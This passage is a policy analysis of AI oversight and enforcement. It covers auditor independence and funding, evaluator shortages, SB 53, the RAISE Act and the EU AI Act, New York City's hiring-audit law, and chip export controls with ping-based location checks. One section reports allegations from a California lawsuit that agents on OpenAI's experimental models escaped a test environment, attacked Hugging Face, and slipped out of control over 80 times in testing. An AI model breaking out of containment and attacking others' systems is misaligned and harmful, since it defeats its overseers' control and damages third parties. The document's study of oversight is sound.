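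Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and go out for drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic compares it to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. Those examiners work for an authority with legal powers, whereas METR needs the company's invitation. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit friendships, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works, and some companies may object to an evaluator who has just seen a competitor's secrets.

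### Who should pay

Free credits are one way for a company to support an audit without paying the auditor a fee. The main alternatives solve different problems.

| Who pays | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Quick to arrange and needs no public money | The auditor may fear losing the next contract |
| Donors | The auditor can refuse company money | Donors choose the priorities and can stop giving |
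| All developers, through a levy | No company can cut an auditor's income over a bad report | Someone has to set the levy and share out the money |
| The state | Can combine funding with a legal right of access | Budgets can fall, and public salaries may be too low |

The sums are small for the largest developers. A levy of 0.01% of revenue would raise $5 million a year from a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. That is enough for about five audits lasting several months each, at the $1 million minimum given by Brundage and colleagues. It would also cover the credits for a dozen inquiries like the one at OpenAI. Small start-ups would pay very little, but so would well-funded companies that have not yet sold anything.

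Even an evaluator funded by a levy would still depend on the developer's machines and usage limits, because only the developer can run its unreleased models. OpenAI's unusually high limits allowed METR to work through its records quickly. A law could require companies to provide such access at cost and have an outside body decide how much access the evaluator needs.

Free credits can also weaken an evaluator's own controls. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that attackers stole one of METR's API keys in March and used about $600,000 of free credits, 1.5 times the figure for the entire OpenAI inquiry, and that nobody noticed for weeks. An evaluator that paid its own bills might have noticed sooner. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. But a company that opens its internal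 systems has to consider the evaluator's security as well as its honesty. Strict security requirements would raise the price of an audit and favour large firms over small non-profits.

Governments are becoming more involved. According to Stan, the European Union appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, and California's legislature has passed a bill that would have the state certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. Certification would help companies and the public recognise competent evaluators, but it would not by itself give those evaluators money or access.

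### How many evaluators there are

The teams that have done this work are very small. Three people investigated the OpenAI incident, one or two tested each company's monitoring systems, and six have staff-level access at Anthropic. The European scientific panel is larger, with 60 experts, but its members may not be free to spend months inside a company.

The Anthropic assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every three months at the six companies that have promised to hire auditors would take roughly 660 person-weeks a year, or about 14 full-time evaluators who each work 46 weeks. That seems achievable, but the assessment covered mainly one question. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If each company had ten such roles and a permanent audit team, the six companies would need 60 evaluators.

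If five full-time evaluators were available for assessments like the one at Anthropic, each company would get an assessment about every nine months. Ten evaluators would shorten the interval to a little over four months. Both intervals are long for companies that release several models a year. In either case, evaluators would also have to interrupt their other work to conduct an urgent inquiry after an incident.

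If companies had to pass an audit before a release, a shortage of evaluators would raise audit prices. A developer that loses $10 million for every month of delay would gain by paying several million dollars to go first, even though the evaluators' work costs a few hundred thousand. Smaller developers would wait longest. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators according to risk, but it would then have to decide whose product is delayed.

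More money would not end the shortage immediately, because people who can assess a frontier model can usually also get a job building one. Companies are looking beyond METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators and mentions early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic asks evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they assess. Large consultancies can supply staff quickly, but they may lack that expertise. Eric Syphard, who leads AI work at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out matters such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Training more evaluators will take time, and until they are ready, each additional audit will take some staff away from other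 audits.

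## Legal record: AI laws and voluntary commitments in operation

METR entered AI companies by invitation. A law can give outsiders a right to enter, but under most American laws on frontier AI, companies must provide documents and nobody is sent to check them. Authorities have brought few cases so far. Evidence from New York City's rules on hiring algorithms, the best-studied AI law, suggests that there can be many breaches even when there are few cases.

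### What each regime checks

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog. The law does not require an outside audit.

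California's SB 53 relies partly on employees to reveal what the documents leave out. It requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the law. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but they can win only court orders and legal fees. Employees who report a breach get no share of any resulting fine, unlike whistleblowers under the US securities fraud programme described earlier.

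Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois goes further on verification. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, its SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an annual independent audit and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.

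California's SB 813 regulates AI auditors but does not require AI companies to be audited. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending those that mislead the state, have conflicts of interest or neglect security (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An auditor may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result. This bars companies from paying more for a favourable result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client.

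No company has to hire one of these auditors. The incentive to do so is that a completed audit is relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in court if somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system. A favourable audit could therefore help a developer's defence, but a critical one could help the plaintiff, which gives a cautious company a reason to choose a narrow audit or none.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would set a separate standard while national and international ones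 were still developing. Virginia has ordered a study of auditor licensing that could lead to a bill in early 2027.

The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator the most intrusive powers. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

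Under the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies therefore have to choose auditors before they know the standards the auditors will apply.

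Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise even if one buys a thorough audit and the other a superficial one. An assessor might also review controls it had helped design. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real. California's criteria could help fill it, but they are not due for another year.

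| Regime | What is checked, and how deeply | Who checks | Largest penalty | Enforcer and its resources | Cases by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety plans, model reports and incident reports, on paper | State offices, without routine audits | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, who is building an AI unit | None announced under SB 53 itself |
| California SB 813 | The auditors' competence and independence | Government Operations Agency | Loss of the auditor's designation | The bill appropriates no money | Criteria due January 2028 |
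| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports, on paper | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $3 million for a repeated violation | Attorney general and the new office | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety plans, with a yearly outside audit | Independent auditors | No figure in Transparency Coalition's summary | No figure reported | New law |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents, and the model itself if the Commission asks | AI Office and outside experts | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | About 125 AI Office staff in 2025, for all its tasks | Power to fine began in August 2026 |
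| White House Accord | Internal controls, to an undefined depth | Auditors the company chooses | None | No enforcer with legal powers | Auditors due 31 December 2026 |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the European ceiling is $1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum penalty per violation. In the earlier example, a developer gained $180 million by skipping a test, and an inspection found half of such breaches. The maximum European fine would deter that developer if the regulator inspected 24% of releases. To deter the same developer, California would have to inspect every release and count at least 360 separate violations in each breach.

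Enforcers publish much less about their staff and budgets than about fines. The AI Office's 125 people also handled research funding and industrial policy, which left far fewer to examine models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been "beefing up" his office's expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. His office also investigated xAI over sexualised images of real people, and Bonta said that stopping the conduct would not excuse what the company had already done. A general consumer-protection office has to divide new specialists among many such problems.

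### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 offers the best evidence of what happens after an AI law takes effect. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use a covered tool to screen candidates have had to get an annual independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

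The audit is technically narrow and centers on the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits that report the same ratio may therefore involve very different amounts of checking.

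For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

These numbers are consistent with widespread violation but do not prove it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs the other criteria. Employers decide whether their own tools meet this test, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls "unfettered discretion". An employer whose recruiters glance at a score before rejecting someone can conclude that it needs no audit. It then posts nothing, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer that uses no algorithm or one that knowingly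 breaks the law.

The students' study calls this "null compliance", because an observer cannot tell from a missing audit which kind of employer it is. The true compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which nobody outside those employers knows. The next table assumes that all 18 employers with posted audits were covered.

| Share of employers the law covers | Employers that needed an audit | Compliance rate |
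|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 20 | About 90% |
| 10% | 39 | 46% |
| 25% | 98 | 18% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |
| 100% | 391 | 5% |

The 18 audits could therefore reflect nearly full compliance or almost none. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, attributes the problem to a late drafting change that narrowed the law, which had at first covered most automated hiring tools. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless" and that the low numbers were unsurprising given employers' wide discretion. If the law had required employers to declare every automated hiring tool, including those they considered exempt, the city could have checked the exemptions. Townsend's auditing model also supports such checks, since reports that excuse a company from a burden are the ones that most need checking.

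The state comptroller later audited the city's enforcement over the two years to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that state auditors found at least 17 potential breaches at the same companies.

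If all 17 potential breaches were real, the city's reviews found about 6% of the breaches at the companies they covered. Some may not have been real, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But even if only a third were, the city would have missed most of them. The 32 companies also may not represent all employers, so the results don't establish that half of New York's employers break the law.

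The city received only two complaints in two years, too few to make up for the weak reviews. According to a newsletter from the comptroller, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), job applicants often do not know that an AI tool has screened them, and the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Complaints therefore depend on notices that non-compliant employers leave out.

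A rough calculation suggests that little deterrence remained. If the law covered 5,000 employers, the city reviewed 16 a year, each review found a breach 6% of the time, and the city imposed the full $1,500 for every day of the year, an employer that ignored the law would face an expected fine of about $100 a year. Even if the reviews had caught every breach, the expected fine would have been only about $1,750, so the city needed many more reviews as well as better ones.

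DLA Piper reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews. For the first two years, then, the city usually did not respond to likely breaches because it had not noticed them. Since the audit, the city has promised improvements, and DLA Piper has advised employers to prepare for stricter checks.

### Promises to the White House

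Voluntary commitments pose a similar problem of evidence. In a predecessor to the September Accord, 16 companies promised the White House in 2023 and 2024 that they would, among other things, test their models, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

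The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation from the company, which is a weaker finding than a broken promise. They deliberately excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The method is fair in that every company controls its own score, but it can penalise a company for keeping its defences secret and reward one for describing them well. Some signatories also barely developed models and had few weights to protect. The low security score is therefore a good measure of how little the public can verify, but not of how easily a thief could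 steal the weights.

The wording also gave companies discretion. The first seven signatories promised to apply the commitments to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. A company that never passed that level could claim to have kept the commitments without doing anything. For the companies that joined in September 2023, the White House closed this gap by changing the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

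The government did not respond to the shortfalls. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did about each commitment. For the Accord, that would mean a report by the end of March 2027. A new scorecard could then compare the companies' own accounts with their auditors' findings, which was impossible for the 2023 promises.

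### SB 53 and the case against OpenAI

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety plan required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI argued that the plan required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project replied that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

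The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that a company writes for itself. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that SB 53 requires little, since a company can adopt almost any safety plan as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly. But a precise plan is easier to break than a vague one, so if the state punished a company for breaking a detailed promise, competitors could respond by promising less. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and it has not announced a case over the model.

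The hack of Hugging Face drew a much stronger response. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test environment and attacked the platform. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in mid-November, seeking penalties and a court order. This was fast for a public prosecutor, but the four months from attack to lawsuit are longer than the 30,000-chip training run described earlier.

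The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned this only after it had started asking.

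SB 53's reporting duty might not have revealed those 80 incidents even if OpenAI had fully complied. According to Regulatory Oversight's summary, developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceptively bypasses its developer's controls outside testing, if this significantly raises catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes a test, damages another company's computers and injures nobody may meet neither condition. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to secure better reporting of serious incidents.

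This may help explain why the complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53. The suit could still draw on SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws. That law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. The total will depend on how a court counts violations. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more than the penalties.

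The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the company allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR, which had no legal powers, had received more than 70,000 messages and files from OpenAI about the same hack. The two requests were not equivalent, since the state wanted information about every incident and METR was looking at one period that OpenAI had chosen. Still, a company has good reason to tell a prosecutor less than it tells a reviewer it invited, because anything it hands over may become evidence against it.

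No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state proves them, the case will show that California can punish a large failure after it becomes public, but it will provide little evidence about small failures that no victim notices.

The lawsuit gives some idea of what enforcement costs. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. If they all worked on it full-time for a year at $300,000 each, including overheads, the state would spend $2.4 million before paying for any technical experts. That is more than the maximum fine for two violations of SB 53. An attorney general who had to recover costs from fines would rarely bring such a case, although the office may also value deterrence and public attention. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) presents the suit as a way to stop the public from paying to protect itself against OpenAI's experiments.

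### Companies outside the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds everyone who sells a covered model in Europe, so companies that do not sign have to show compliance in some other way.

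Most large Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

The Commission responded with guidance and told signatories that the AI Office would focus on whether they followed the code. During the first year, it would treat signatories that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information and access, because the AI Office would know less about how they complied. This resembles Harrington's scheme, in which companies in better standing face fewer inspections.

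The arrangement works only if the extra scrutiny of companies that don't sign is more burdensome than following the code. The AI Office has a small staff and can make few deep inquiries, so a company may prefer an occasional letter from the Office to detailed commitments that somebody could check. Signatures are therefore a poor measure of compliance, since a signatory may neglect its promises and a company that refused to sign may have strong safeguards.

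Meta and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026, both joined the White House Accord, which carries no legal penalties. Meta had earlier refused to sign a code linked to a law with large penalties. It said it objected to the code's content, but its decisions are also consistent with companies signing more readily when the penalties for a breach are smaller.

### Few breaches or few discoveries

A regulator that has brought few cases can argue that companies are obeying the law. For frontier AI this is plausible in some respects, because SB 53 covers only a handful of companies, all of them have lawyers, and publishing a safety plan costs little compared with their revenue. Many had published such plans before the law required them. The law is also less than a year old, and a careful investigation can take longer than that.

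The number of cases is nevertheless weak evidence for this reading. Suppose ten developers are subject to a law and the regulator finds each breach with the 6% probability implied by the New York City audit. The chance that the regulator finds nothing is 94% if one developer is breaking the law and 74% if five are, so a record without cases would barely help distinguish the two situations. If audits found 70% of breaches, those chances would be 30% and 0.2%, and a record without cases would be strong evidence against widespread violations.

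The 6% comes from a city office that dealt with thousands of unfamiliar employers, and a state that watches ten famous companies should do better. Journalists, competitors and groups such as the Midas Project also watch these companies, but they mainly see published documents and released models. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about most of its 80 losses of control before the attorney general asked, and the state has few occasions to make such requests under a law without routine inspections.

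Narrow rules are another reason there are few enforcement cases. A New York employer may not need an audit if a recruiter makes the final choice, and a company may not have to report a model's escape during testing if no one is injured. Many capable models, probably including most of Anthropic's from 2026, fall below SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. In all these situations, the public may remain exposed to the risk the law was meant to reduce even though the company complies fully and more inspectors would find no breach.

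The evidence from New York City suggests that detection was weak, because a second review of the same companies found many more likely breaches. It is not yet clear whether the same is true of SB 53. California could learn more by copying the comptroller's method, which needs no new technology. An independent team could examine a small random sample of safety plans and incident records, with access to staff and internal logs, and compare its findings with what the state already knew. There are so few developers that even three such reviews would cover a large part of the industry. Illinois's yearly audits will produce similar evidence if the auditors get enough access and the state reads their reports. In California, mandatory audits under SB 27 would not begin until October 2028 and would cover only the reports that bill requires.

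The three main federal bills, none of which is law, would rely less on finding breaches afterwards. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would have to prove their case before earning anything from it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have less to enforce. Approval in advance works only as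 well as the tests behind it, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

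## Enforcement record: export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, whereas California's frontier AI law is less than a year old. Unlike most AI laws so far, the export controls have led to criminal charges, guilty pleas and several estimates of how much cheating enforcers miss.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, defines controlled chips by their performance. A company needs a licence to send them to China and some other countries. The seller also has to find out who the buyer is and what the chips are for. Several departments review each licence application, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, wants the bureau to consult those departments before it changes or removes a licence's conditions.

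After the sale, officers stationed abroad visit some buyers to check that the chips are still there. If any are missing, the bureau can fine the seller, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

Most of these checks take place before the chips leave. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls assume somebody can verify how a buyer uses a chip, notice if it is diverted through a third country and stop restricted companies from renting similar computing power. The controls provide no means of doing any of this.

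### Staff and money

Kessler (2026) gave Congress the main enforcement figures in *FY27 BIS Budget*. Kessler, who heads the bureau, said its enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The figures for the whole bureau come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
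| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |

The number of officers abroad has already doubled. In June 2025 the bureau had 12 and planned to have 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

These numbers are small compared with the trade the bureau polices. China legally imported almost $18 billion of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. One Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, about 38 times the bureau's current annual enforcement budget. That budget also has to cover every other controlled product, from software to chipmaking machines.

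Fines have grown much faster than staff. Kessler reported that the bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued more enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines. The claim is plausible on these totals, since the requested increase for enforcement is $179 million. But the three settlements Kessler described, which total $383 million, involved chipmaking equipment, design software, and micro-electronics and automotive software, and none was for smuggling AI chips. An agency that justifies its budget with fines also has a reason to prefer cases against large companies that can afford them to visits that prevent diversion but bring in no money.

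### How many chips reached China

In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

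CNAS had no count of smuggled chips, so it modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies resell small orders, and in the other, apparently genuine cloud companies buy large ones. It ran many simulations with different assumptions about the number and size of orders. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' figures implied a total stock of around 100,000 chips, although CNAS considers those figures unreliable.

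Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the estimate to the end of 2025 and used two methods. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100:

- The diversion method starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion or disappearance of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then increases it to allow for undetected cases. The median result is 530,000.
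- The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds chips that buyers obtain without going through such sellers. The median result is 700,000.

Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The chips would have cost about $12 billion at the price per H100-equivalent implied by the largest US prosecution.

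The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Suppose half of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, or 141,000, reached China. If that is 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 176,000. If it is 25%, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the total is 564,000, and if it is 10%, the total is 1.4 million. Epoch AI based the 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is not a measured rate for chip smuggling.

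The resale method does not rely on that detection rate, so it is encouraging that the two results are close. But they are not fully independent, because both methods use some of the same press reports. Neither result includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet, a practice US rules generally allowed at the time.

### What the 2026 cases add

The largest prosecution concerns servers from a US manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The plea strengthens the evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how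 many chips reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers there, although prosecutors appear to believe most of the shipments went to China.

According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges. In that time, a company could have completed nine training runs like the earlier three-month example. The bureau put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment, but much of the hardware had already left.

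Such schemes can be profitable. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At 1.5 times, smugglers would make $1.25 billion on $2.5 billion of servers, before their other costs. With a 25% chance of detection, Becker's condition requires a penalty of more than $5 billion, about 20 times the largest settlement Kessler described. Few middlemen could pay that, which is a reason to bring criminal charges against individuals as well.

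In the Megaspeed case, a simple form of compute accounting revealed possible diversion without any special hardware. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's records of the company's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 chips could have an innocent explanation, such as incomplete records. But on 8 December 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that an electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

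The known cases share some features described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026): companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Checking the buyer's paperwork at the time of sale is a weak safeguard against a company set up to pass that check.

### Proving where a chip is

Location verification would let the bureau check chips after the sale without visiting them. In the version known as ping-based verification, the chip proves that it is close to a server whose position is known:

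1. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key in the chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. The server sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and records how long the reply took.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. Other servers can repeat the test to narrow down the area.

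A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. It has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies by fibre after t milliseconds is at most 100t kilometres away. Over any link, the limit is 150t kilometres, because nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum.

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, or within 1,000 if the signal went through fibre. Hainan and mainland China are almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is in neither. Slow networks make the test less precise, since each additional millisecond adds 100–150 kilometres to the possible distance. A data centre 150 kilometres from the Chinese border would need a server nearby and a reply within one millisecond to rule out China completely.

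An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive faster than physics allows. A fast enough reply can therefore prove that the chip is outside China. A late or missing reply proves little, because the chip may have been smuggled or may be broken, switched off or on a slow connection.

Investigating these ambiguous results could cost more than the test itself. Ansari estimated that chip location checks would cost less than $1 million over several years, or under a dollar per chip if a million chips use the system. But if 0.1% of those chips stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, the bureau would have 1,000 cases a month to investigate, or 40 for each officer now stationed abroad. The bureau could reduce this work by concentrating on buyers with large numbers of unresponsive chips.

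The method also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Anyone who extracted it could respond to the test from somewhere else, so the key needs much stronger protection against a state's engineers than against an ordinary reseller. Chips sold without the feature may need new software before they can respond, and their owners may refuse to install it. The test locates only the chip, and its user may be logged in from another country.

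### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to make exporters secure advanced chips against diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the act. Both chambers still have to vote on the defence bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress is on track to pass the controls within days.

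The Act might not require chips to report their location. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July, accepted ping-based checks, but also periodic site audits, certificates from US companies that all their chips are accounted for, and other methods chosen by the department. These methods differ greatly in how much they verify, since a certificate is a statement by the company being checked. The committee's March version gives the department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement.

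Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version of the Act calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the argument for keeping audit dates secret also applies to these inspections. The department could require random, unannounced inspections in its regulations without changing the Act.

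Opponents and supporters of the bill disagree about whether its tracking requirements are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, has called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The timing method relies on well-understood physics and cryptography, but it has not been proven to work reliably on millions of chips, some of which their owners want to hide.

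Security and trust are harder to judge. Any new function in a chip's software can contain a flaw, and foreign customers may fear that location reporting could later allow surveillance or remote shutdown. Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. A chip that only signs random numbers reveals much less than one that logs its work, but customers would need independent tests of the software to know that the chip does nothing else.

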